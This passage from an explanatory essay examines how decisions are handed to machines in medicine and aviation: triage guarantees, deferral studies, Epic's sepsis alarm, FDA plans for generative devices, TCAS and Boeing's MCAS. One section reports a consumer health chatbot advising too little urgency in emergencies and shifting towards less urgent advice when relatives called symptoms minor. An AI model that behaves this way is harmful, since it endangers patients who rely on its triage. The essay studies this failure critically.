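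A simplified case shows where the confidence comes from. Suppose a hospital fixes one cut-off beforehand and finds that none of the 299 calibration patients below it is sick. If 1 per cent of such patients were sick, the chance of seeing none in 299 would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent. With 100 patients, none of them sick, it could be equally confident only that the share was below about 3 per cent. The full method must also correct for trying many cut-offs on the same patients.

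Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this with a model for reading head scans at a hospital other than the one where it was trained. False positives fell from 233 to 8, and 14 per cent of the scans went into the uncertain group.

The calculation assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration set. If the population changes, the result no longer applies to the patients now arriving. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients are sick, and that the low-risk group contains 800 patients, 8 of them sick, or 1 per cent. An outbreak then raises the number of sick patients to 150 in every 1,000, while the cut-off stays the same and the model classifies sick and healthy patients as accurately as before. The low-risk group now contains about 733 patients, 24 of them sick, or 3.3 per cent, but the hospital still believes the rate is 1 per cent.

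The guarantee also applies only to the low-risk group as a whole, so one kind of patient within it, such as people with an unusual form of the disease, may have a much higher rate of illness than 1 per cent. Conformal triage therefore requires someone to keep checking whether the patients are still of the same sort, though this is easier for an operator than judging how good the model is.

### When confidence misleads

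One safeguard for unfamiliar patients would be a model whose confidence drops on their cases, so that it refers them to a doctor. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, showed how badly this could fail. They trained models on American retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and tested them on photographs from India. The two sets differed in patients, cameras, image quality and the patients' other illnesses.

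The researchers measured how well a model ranked patients by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A standard model had an AUROC of 0.94 on all the Indian images. The researchers then removed the images about which the model was least sure, as if referring them to a doctor, and recalculated the AUROC on the rest. It fell to 0.91 after they removed half of the images and to 0.82 after they removed 70 per cent. It should have risen, as it did on American images.

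The model's confident mistakes caused this. It gave each image a score, positive for diseased and negative for healthy, and the distance from zero served as the measure of confidence. Many healthy Indian eyes scored far above zero, some further from zero than any eye the model correctly classified as healthy. Referral removed the images nearest zero first, so these errors made up a growing share of the images left to the model.

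More advanced methods did not help much. One model had also trained on unlabelled images from both countries, which should have prepared it for the Indian ones. Instead, it mostly learned to tell the two sets of images apart, perhaps by their contrast or resolution, and it separated the countries more clearly than it separated the healthy from the sick. Methods designed to estimate uncertainty better failed in a similar way.

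The failure was less severe when measured by accuracy. The standard model was 86 per cent accurate without referral and averaged 90 per cent over all referral rates, so referring cases still helped somewhat. Operators might have missed the problem if they tracked only accuracy, or overestimated its severity if they looked only at the AUROC.

Srivastava and colleagues then tested new combinations of training and referral methods, which typically improved on the earlier ones by more than 10 per cent. This fixed the failure on known sets of images, for which the researchers had the right answers. But in the 2025 tests on noisy and blurred medical images, systems that had learned when to defer performed badly again.

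### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known failure in use of a rule for handing medical decisions to AI involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, included in its software a model that repeatedly scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. A score above a threshold could trigger an alert. The model only sorted patients into those staff should see now and those who could wait. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large independent test had appeared.

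In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552, about 7 per cent, involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. At a threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. An alert could have helped most with the septic patients whose doctors were slow to give antibiotics, but the model flagged only 183 of these patients, 7 per cent of all those with sepsis.

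Most of this was due to a flaw in the rule from the start, at least for the University of Michigan's hospital, and not to nurses misreading scores. The hospital had relied on the maker's figures, which were based on a different definition of when sepsis begins. The first wave of COVID-19 made the problem worse by filling the wards with feverish patients, and in April 2020 the hospital switched off the alerts because too many were false.

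Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released an overhauled model that used a more common definition of sepsis and relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. The reliance on antibiotic orders was an important weakness, because a model that treats a doctor's order as a sign of sepsis can appear accurate without giving the doctor new information. A later Michigan study of about 77,000 patients measured this problem in the original model. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay and 0.62 before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53 before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a suspected infection of the blood, so the alarm was little better than chance when doctors did not already suspect an infection.

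These figures describe the original version, and a hospital that has retrained the newer one needs its own measurements. In 2021, Epic's customers lacked a comparison with the real alternative, a doctor who had already noticed that the patient looked ill.

### Doctors who know that the machine declined

All the deferral calculations so far assume that the person decides a deferred case exactly as they would have without a machine. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. Nearly all worked in hospital medicine, and they included doctors as well as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training.

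Each clinician assessed nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, slightly altered for privacy. In this condition, the lungs cannot supply the body properly. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have any combination of them or none. The clinicians saw the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100 and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. A panel of doctors had already determined the correct diagnoses from the patients' records.

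Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI model gave a likelihood for each cause. The model had made 135 predictions for the study's 45 patients. The researchers had found that 28 of these, spread over 23 patients, were right only 10 per cent of the time. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 bad predictions. This second group first had to confirm they understood that the message gave no indication either way.

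Because the researchers chose the bad predictions by hand, they could study how the clinicians reacted separately from how well any deferral method works. A real method would hide fewer of the bad predictions and more of the good ones. The results below cover only those 28 difficult judgements.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
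| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Average difficulty rating, from 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Deferral worked when judged by accuracy, the measure that most designers use. Bad predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, and hiding them restored nearly all of the loss. The benefit was larger for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose accuracy fell by 21 points when they saw bad predictions and recovered by 15 when the predictions were hidden. Doctors' accuracy fell by 6 points and recovered by 4.

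But clinicians made different kinds of mistakes when they knew that the model had declined. They missed 46 per cent of the conditions that were present, against 39 per cent without AI, a relative rise of 18 per cent. Missed treatments rose by 35 per cent. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, so the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. They may have given more weight to the causes that had a visible prediction, because those came to mind. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and prompted slower reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The difficulty ratings fit the third explanation, though the differences are small.

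Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could also account for part of the change. Missed diagnoses were almost as common among clinicians who saw the bad predictions (44 per cent) as among those who did not (46 per cent). Bad predictions would be expected to cause some additional misses, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the message itself and how much from working with an AI at all. The study was also an online survey, so the clinicians' decisions did not affect real patients.

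Even so, anyone who assumes that a deferred case is decided as if no AI existed now needs evidence for it each time. The assumption can be roughly right about accuracy but wrong about harm. If the study's averages hold, deferral adds 7 missed diagnoses for every 100 conditions that are present and removes 6 false diagnoses for every 100 that are absent. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the extra misses outweigh the avoided false alarms whenever more than about 8 per cent of the deferred conditions are present. If the two are equally bad, deferral is worse than no AI only when more than about 46 per cent are present.

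This weakens CoDoC's figures more than MASAI's. CoDoC's figures are based on opinions that clinicians formed without knowing that a machine had passed them the case. If knowing made them more reluctant to diagnose, CoDoC would miss more cancers than the records suggest. In MASAI, the radiologists knew the score and why a second reader was or was not involved, so any effect on their judgement is already in the results.

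### Classes for whole products

A hospital can measure how its own staff behave, but a regulator has to classify a product before most hospitals have used it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long sorted medical devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). Generative AI, which produces text or other content, is harder to classify because it can respond to almost anything a user types. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft or final guidance, and the FDA left open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes.

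The paper proposes a grid that classifies each function of a device by what it does and by how much harm could follow, from limited to severe, if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on the first axis: giving information without directing the user, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. A score for the risk of a future heart attack belongs in the first position, and a strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency department belongs in the second.

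| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | hydrocortisone for poison ivy | whether to seek emergency care for chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts by itself | prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Riskier functions would require more evidence. The grid is better than a scale based on autonomy alone, because advice about chest pain can be more dangerous than an automatic prescription for a sore throat. It also accounts for whether the user can notice a mistake. The FDA is considering placing functions that patients use directly, as well as laboratory tests and measurements, higher on the harm axis, because the people who rely on them often cannot check them.

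The FDA would judge a function by what it does, whatever the label says, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation would not make it count as lower risk. The agency would also count errors in both directions. A device that sends everybody to an emergency department would do harm too, though referral is often treated as harmless.

### Conversations that move across the grid

A conversation can start in one part of the grid and end in another. Someone may ask a chatbot what a blood pressure reading means, then mention dizziness, and a few messages later ask whether to skip tonight's tablets. The same product has gone from explaining a number to directing a treatment, without anyone deciding to use it for something riskier.

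If the maker classifies the product by how conversations usually begin, the risk class will be too low for some conversations. Classifying by the worst thing anyone could ask would put nearly every general chatbot in the highest class. The FDA proposes to assess risk over realistic courses that a conversation might take. This seems the right basis for classification, but somebody must decide beforehand which courses are realistic, and users may take others.

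Two studies from February 2026 show why the behaviour of both the chatbot and its users matters. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI had launched the month before. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's sex or adding a relative's opinion, producing 960 answers. The service recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of the cases that doctors judged to be emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, or failing breathing, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

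When the description mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. An operator who had classified the service by its answers to plain medical descriptions would have missed this shift, which matters because real people do repeat what their relatives think. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use the service. The descriptions were indeed complete accounts written by clinicians, whereas a real user might give less information at first and answer questions later. The company has since released newer models, so the 52 per cent applies to the service as it was in early 2026.

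Researchers at Oxford ran the other study, with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a medical scenario and said what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right level of urgency in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right urgency in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group.

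The models dated from 2024 and are far behind current ones, but the size of the gap is still instructive because better medical knowledge alone would not close it. Participants left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model gave. A regulator who classified these models by their own answers would not have been assessing the help that patients received.

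### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after

The FDA's proposed testing resembles how doctors qualify. A device would first take something like a written exam on skills such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and staying within its intended role. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five options, from least to most rigorous: past cases, "shadow" use (the device runs but clinicians do not see its output), conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

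The Michigan and Oxford results point to a gap in the cheaper options on this list. Past cases and shadow use can show how often the device is right, but not what a clinician does after seeing its answer or learning that it has none. For a device that defers, these methods would miss the effect that Jabbour and colleagues measured.

The most consequential idea the FDA is considering in the paper is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely once it is on sale. The maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for falling performance as patients or the underlying model change. The FDA could also approve plans in advance for some later changes to the device.

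Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and a supplier may change the underlying model without warning. The firm sells services of this kind and has campaigned for the change since 2024, but its argument has merit regardless. Epic's model, which the FDA had not reviewed, shows both the value of monitoring and the risk of relying on it. Its pre-release figures did not predict its performance in Michigan, and data from actual use revealed the problem, but by then hundreds of hospitals had the alarm.

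Monitoring is also weakest where the harm is rare and serious. If a chatbot misses an emergency in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 500 conversations has about a 39 per cent chance of containing even one such case. Clinicians would need to review about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance, and they would have to recognise the missed emergency from the text alone. Meanwhile, a chatbot with a million conversations would have missed about a thousand emergencies. Monitoring works much better for frequent, mild errors, because a modest sample will reveal them and they will do little harm in the meantime.

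The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but objects that they give makers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies might otherwise classify similar products differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because companies will design for the boundary instead of the risk if a small difference in wording moves a device into a much more demanding category. The Chamber opposes treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it, arguing that a tool that prepares someone for an appointment differs greatly from one that tells them to change their medication today.

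This last point is sound, but the two tools may be the same chatbot at different moments. A smooth scale would also reduce the incentive to design around boundaries, but someone would still have to place each product on it. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The firm expects that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar 2019 paper on AI devices, the main guidance documents took several years to appear.

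There is little experience with generative devices to base the details on. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds no sign that any of them is generative. Innolitics reports one exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It converses with patients through a language model, but its decisions follow a fixed medical protocol and a clinician supervises. In effect, its makers kept the conversation from moving across the grid by not letting the language model make decisions.

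Hospitals and doctors' groups have focused on who should be accountable for the results. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers are best equipped to evaluate the model, since hospitals cannot inspect its training and updates, but they are less well equipped to evaluate outcomes. If a chatbot tells someone to wait until morning, the developer can read the conversation, but it is usually a hospital that learns what happened overnight.

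## Which cockpit decisions were given to machines in advance, and did the assignments hold?

Aviation regulators have decades of experience with machines they authorised in advance, while the FDA lacks that experience with generative AI. Automatic landing in fog and automatic collision warnings are both still in use, although pilots follow the warnings less reliably than the designers assumed. But a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX played a central part in two crashes less than five months apart that killed 346 people.

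### Landing in fog

In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident arriving in London from Paris made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. In the thickest fog, pilots now have to leave the landing to the machine because they cannot see far enough ahead. An airliner reaches the runway at about 140 knots, or 236 feet per second. If the visual range is 600 feet, the pilot sees each stretch of runway about two and a half seconds before reaching it. At 300 feet, the pilot has less than 1.3 seconds, too little time to judge height and drift and raise the nose for touchdown. Some airlines may let a pilot land by hand with guidance from a head-up display, but a computer still works out the path.

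Each condition in an airline's permission guards against a specific risk. The minimum visual range ensures that the crew can see a few lights to check that they are over the runway. The crosswind limit keeps the landing within the range of winds the manufacturer has tested. The equipment list ensures that the autopilot has a path to follow, and the training requirement ensures that someone on board knows when to abandon the approach.

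An incident at Munich in November 2011 showed how much automatic landings depend on undisturbed guidance beams. In fog, controllers keep other aircraft away from the antennas that send out the beams, because a large metal object can bend a beam. A Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landed automatically in better weather, when this protection was not in force. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the autopilot followed the bent beam, taking the 777 off the runway. Nobody was hurt.

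Regulators also introduced automatic landing slowly. In the early 1960s, the British authorities asked for no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, about a tenth of the rate for ordinary landings. The Trident airliner carried three autopilot channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third. Airlines practised in clear weather, where a pilot could see a mistake and take over, and regulators lowered the minimum visibility in steps. The record in fog has been excellent, but it can't by itself confirm that the target was met, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 30 million fog landings without a fatal accident.

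This success is limited to one task under listed conditions and does not extend to everything an autopilot does. Pilots' confusion about modes has contributed to crashes such as Asiana 214 in 2013. Gawron (2019) presents the official findings on that crash in *Automation in Aviation*.

### When the machine outranks the controller

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one is closest by dividing its distance by the closing speed. Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would be closest in 40 seconds. At cruising height, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, when about 35 seconds remain. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the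 other to descend. TCAS chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilot normally flies it.

For years, the rules were unclear about what a pilot should do if a controller's instruction contradicted a TCAS advisory. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descent advisory to the 757. The 757's crew followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's crew also kept descending, and the controller, who could not see the advisories, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

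The German investigators found that the international rules and the airlines' own instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew therefore had a defensible reason for their actions, and the main fault lay in how the decision had been assigned. The problem had already appeared seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after the same kind of conflict and the violent manoeuvre injured about a hundred people.

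In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The machine is better placed to decide in those last seconds because it updates its estimate every second and coordinates with the other aircraft, while a controller works from a radar picture that updates less often and may not know about the advisory.

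Pilots do not always comply with TCAS advisories. The system is designed on the assumption that they will start to respond within five seconds and quickly reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported on radar recordings of aircraft near Boston that had received climb advisories. Only about 13 per cent of the responses met the assumption. Most of the others were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and in about a quarter of cases the aircraft moved the wrong way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided for themselves what to do, which is dangerous when the other crew is obeying a coordinated advisory, as the 757's crew did over Überlingen.

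Monitoring of this kind led to changes in TCAS. Some pilots had responded to the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed" by adjusting it in the wrong direction, so a later version replaced it with "level off". That version was also better at reversing its advisories when both aircraft were climbing or both were descending. Airbus built an autopilot that can fly the advisory itself, which is the one part of the task that pilots had done unreliably.

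### What a hazard class assumes about pilots

A manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft assigns each possible failure to one of four hazard classes. The last column of the table below illustrates the permitted rates for a fleet of 350 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day.

| Class | Typical effect of the failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | In the example fleet, at most about |
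|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | three a day |
| Major | reduced control or redundancy, noticeably more work | 1 in 100,000 | one every five weeks |
| Hazardous | a large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | one in ten years |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | one in a thousand years |

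A failure that could be catastrophic must also never result from a single fault, however unlikely that fault is.

The effect of a failure often depends on how the crew respond. If the tail pushes the nose down, a pilot who corrects it at once has some extra work, but the aircraft crashes if nobody corrects it. FAA guidance allows manufacturers to assume that pilots will respond appropriately, partly on condition that the design minimises crew errors. This assumption can put a failure in a less severe class, which permits a simpler machine that fails more often.

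### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

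Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones. A given stabiliser movement has less effect on a slower aircraft, so Boeing raised the most that MCAS could move the stabiliser at once from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had classified a false activation in normal flight as "major". After a revision in March 2016, Boeing asked pilots to repeat the assessment in a simulator and kept the classification.

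The classification rested on four assumptions that Boeing used for the flight controls of all its models:

- Crews would readily recognise the false input and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way.
- Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised.

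These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the assumed speed of response to guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move only about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. In the accidents, the first false activations lasted nine or ten seconds.

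The JATR team could find no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second allowance went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, while airline pilots on a routine flight expect none. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events they expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than the standard one second.

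Boeing had a more specific warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing should then have tested its assumption about pilot response times with ordinary crews, although one slow response does not show how most pilots would behave.

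For flight conditions outside the normal range, Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as hazardous, which meant it could occur at most once in ten million flight hours. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the system's failure rate by one in a thousand, the assumed chance of being in those conditions. MCAS itself could therefore fail once in ten thousand hours and still meet the limit. JATR members regarded the one-in-a-thousand figure as a means of choosing flight tests and considered this use of it non-standard.

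### What the simulator left out

To test a false activation, Boeing made the simulator move the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose going down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response regardless of the cause.

But in service the cause matters, because a false sensor reading also has other effects, including the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. A crew with a faulty sensor would therefore have several apparent problems, each with its own procedure, whereas the pilots in the simulator had one clear problem. The JATR team also found, when it visited Boeing's engineering simulator, that the hand-operated trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would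 meet in the aircraft. Those forces grow with speed and with the distance the stabiliser has moved.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch these gaps. JATR members found the description of MCAS scattered over several documents, and some certification documents did not mention its extension to low speeds. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and 45 worked in the FAA office that supervised them. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA specialists who assessed training did not fully understand the function. Most airline pilots did not know it existed.

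### Two accidents and the flight before them

On 28 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker ran for the entire flight. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. He turned it back on, the problem returned, and he disconnected it again. The crew then flew to Jakarta, adjusting the trim with the hand-operated wheel. After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer.

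The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push with the electric trim but did not disconnect it, and they did not fully reverse the last few pushes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency order that described the symptoms and told crews to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off and read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. By then the stabiliser was far out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, so the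 electric trim probably had power again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

Each accident contradicted a different part of the assumption. The Lion Air crew did not identify the fault as one that called for the cutout procedure. The Ethiopian crew did, but they disconnected the electric trim too early and lost the easiest way to move the stabiliser back. The crew of the 28 October flight recovered, but they also disconnected the trim only after several activations. Their recovery therefore does not support the classification, which assumed an immediate response.

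### Which cause of misclassification applied?

MCAS was supposed to act only at a high angle of attack, and in all three flights it acted when the true angle was not high because a sensor gave it false data. The rule itself was sound in that narrow sense, but hazard classes exist because sensors fail. By rating a false activation as major, Boeing assigned its correction to the pilots, and that assignment was wrong before the first passenger flight.

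Boeing expanded MCAS before the aircraft entered service, so from an airline's point of view this was not a case in which the world or system changed after someone had written a sound rule. Boeing also reassessed the class after the change, as a good procedure requires, but relied on the same untested assumption about pilots. A duty to reassess after every change would therefore not have been enough.

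Investigators disagreed about how much the crews contributed. Indonesia's final report listed several failings, including a repair shop's miscalibration of the Lion Air sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB and its French counterpart later objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to crew performance. These are fair points about the accidents, but they do little to defend the classification, because a failure belongs in the major class only if ordinary crews can cope with it, including crews who are startled or imperfectly trained. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, drew a similar distinction when he said the agency's 2019 recommendations addressed the assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

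### What regulators changed

The FAA's review (2022) identifies three main safety issues in the original MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, it could issue repeated commands, and it had too much control over the stabiliser. An independent group of specialists evaluated the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The new version compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Crews also had to train in a simulator before the aircraft returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020.

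After these changes, the outcome depended less on the crew responding quickly and correctly. The NTSB made seven recommendations about the certification process. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew. The JATR had called the guidance on safety assessments "geriatric" in 2019, and the FAA updated its main rule on these assessments in 2024.

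Congress was less consistent about alerts. The 2020 law required airliners certified after the end of 2022 to have a modern system that helps crews prioritise warnings. When two further versions of the MAX were not certified by then, Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing improve their angle-of-attack data and give crews a way to silence false stall warnings.

### Europe's levels of authority

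The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now writing rules for systems that use machine learning and other kinds of AI. It classifies them by how much authority they leave to people. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and the agency's March 2024 guidance subdivides the upper three.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
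|---|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information, without a link to decisions | has no direct contact with it |
| 1A and 1B | improves what the person perceives (1A) or helps choose an action (1B) | decides and acts |
| 2A and 2B | may choose and carry out actions, for the person's own goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | oversees everything and can override it at any time |
| 3A | decides and acts | monitors from a distance and can step in |
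| 3B | decides and acts | has no part in the operation |

In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for applying the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. The proposal covers assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) then opened a draft of further guidance for comment from June to August. The draft extends the framework to Level 3, including operations with nobody present. By September, EASA was moving towards separate requirements for different parts of aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). None of these texts is binding yet.

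None of the three older systems uses machine learning, so EASA's levels do not formally apply to them, but the systems are a useful test of the levels. TCAS would be at Level 1B, because it recommends a manoeuvre and the pilot flies it. But the pilot must obey, so TCAS has more authority than its level suggests. MCAS would be at Level 2, because it acted by itself and pilots could override it at any time. In practice, pilots who had never heard of MCAS had much less authority than Level 2 suggests, because the levels describe who may decide, and the MAX crews could not use that authority without knowing what was happening.

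EASA's 2026 paper warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" EASA's 2024 guidance also initially keeps machine learning out of the most critical uses. In aircraft, it excludes components at the two highest assurance levels, which correspond roughly to hazardous and catastrophic failures. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on somebody classifying the failures correctly. A false MCAS activation in normal flight was officially classed as only "major", so a learning system with the same classification could have been allowed under the guidance.

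### Why two assignments lasted

Measurable conditions helped automatic landing a great deal, because a crew can compare the reported wind and visibility with listed limits. They are not sufficient, however. MCAS also had measurable conditions (flap position, speed and angle of attack), but it relied on one sensor for the angle and could not detect a false reading. The Trident's three channels had addressed this weakness in 1965.

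A long safety record is good evidence only about the arrangement that was in use. The 737 had flown since 1967, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots had apparently worked on its other models. But MCAS on the MAX differed in important ways from an earlier version on a military tanker. Decades of safe flying therefore made the assumptions look better supported than they were. The safety record of automatic landing is more informative because regulators extended the same task to worse weather in small steps.

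Testing with real crews does not clearly separate TCAS from MCAS. Boeing used pilots in its simulator but gave them an easier problem than the one they would face. The designers of TCAS also misjudged how pilots would respond, and investigators learned this largely from flights in service. The misjudgment did less harm with TCAS because a late or weak response usually still increased the distance between the aircraft, and most advisories did not involve an imminent collision. With MCAS, the stabiliser moved further with each second of delay and became harder to move back by hand.

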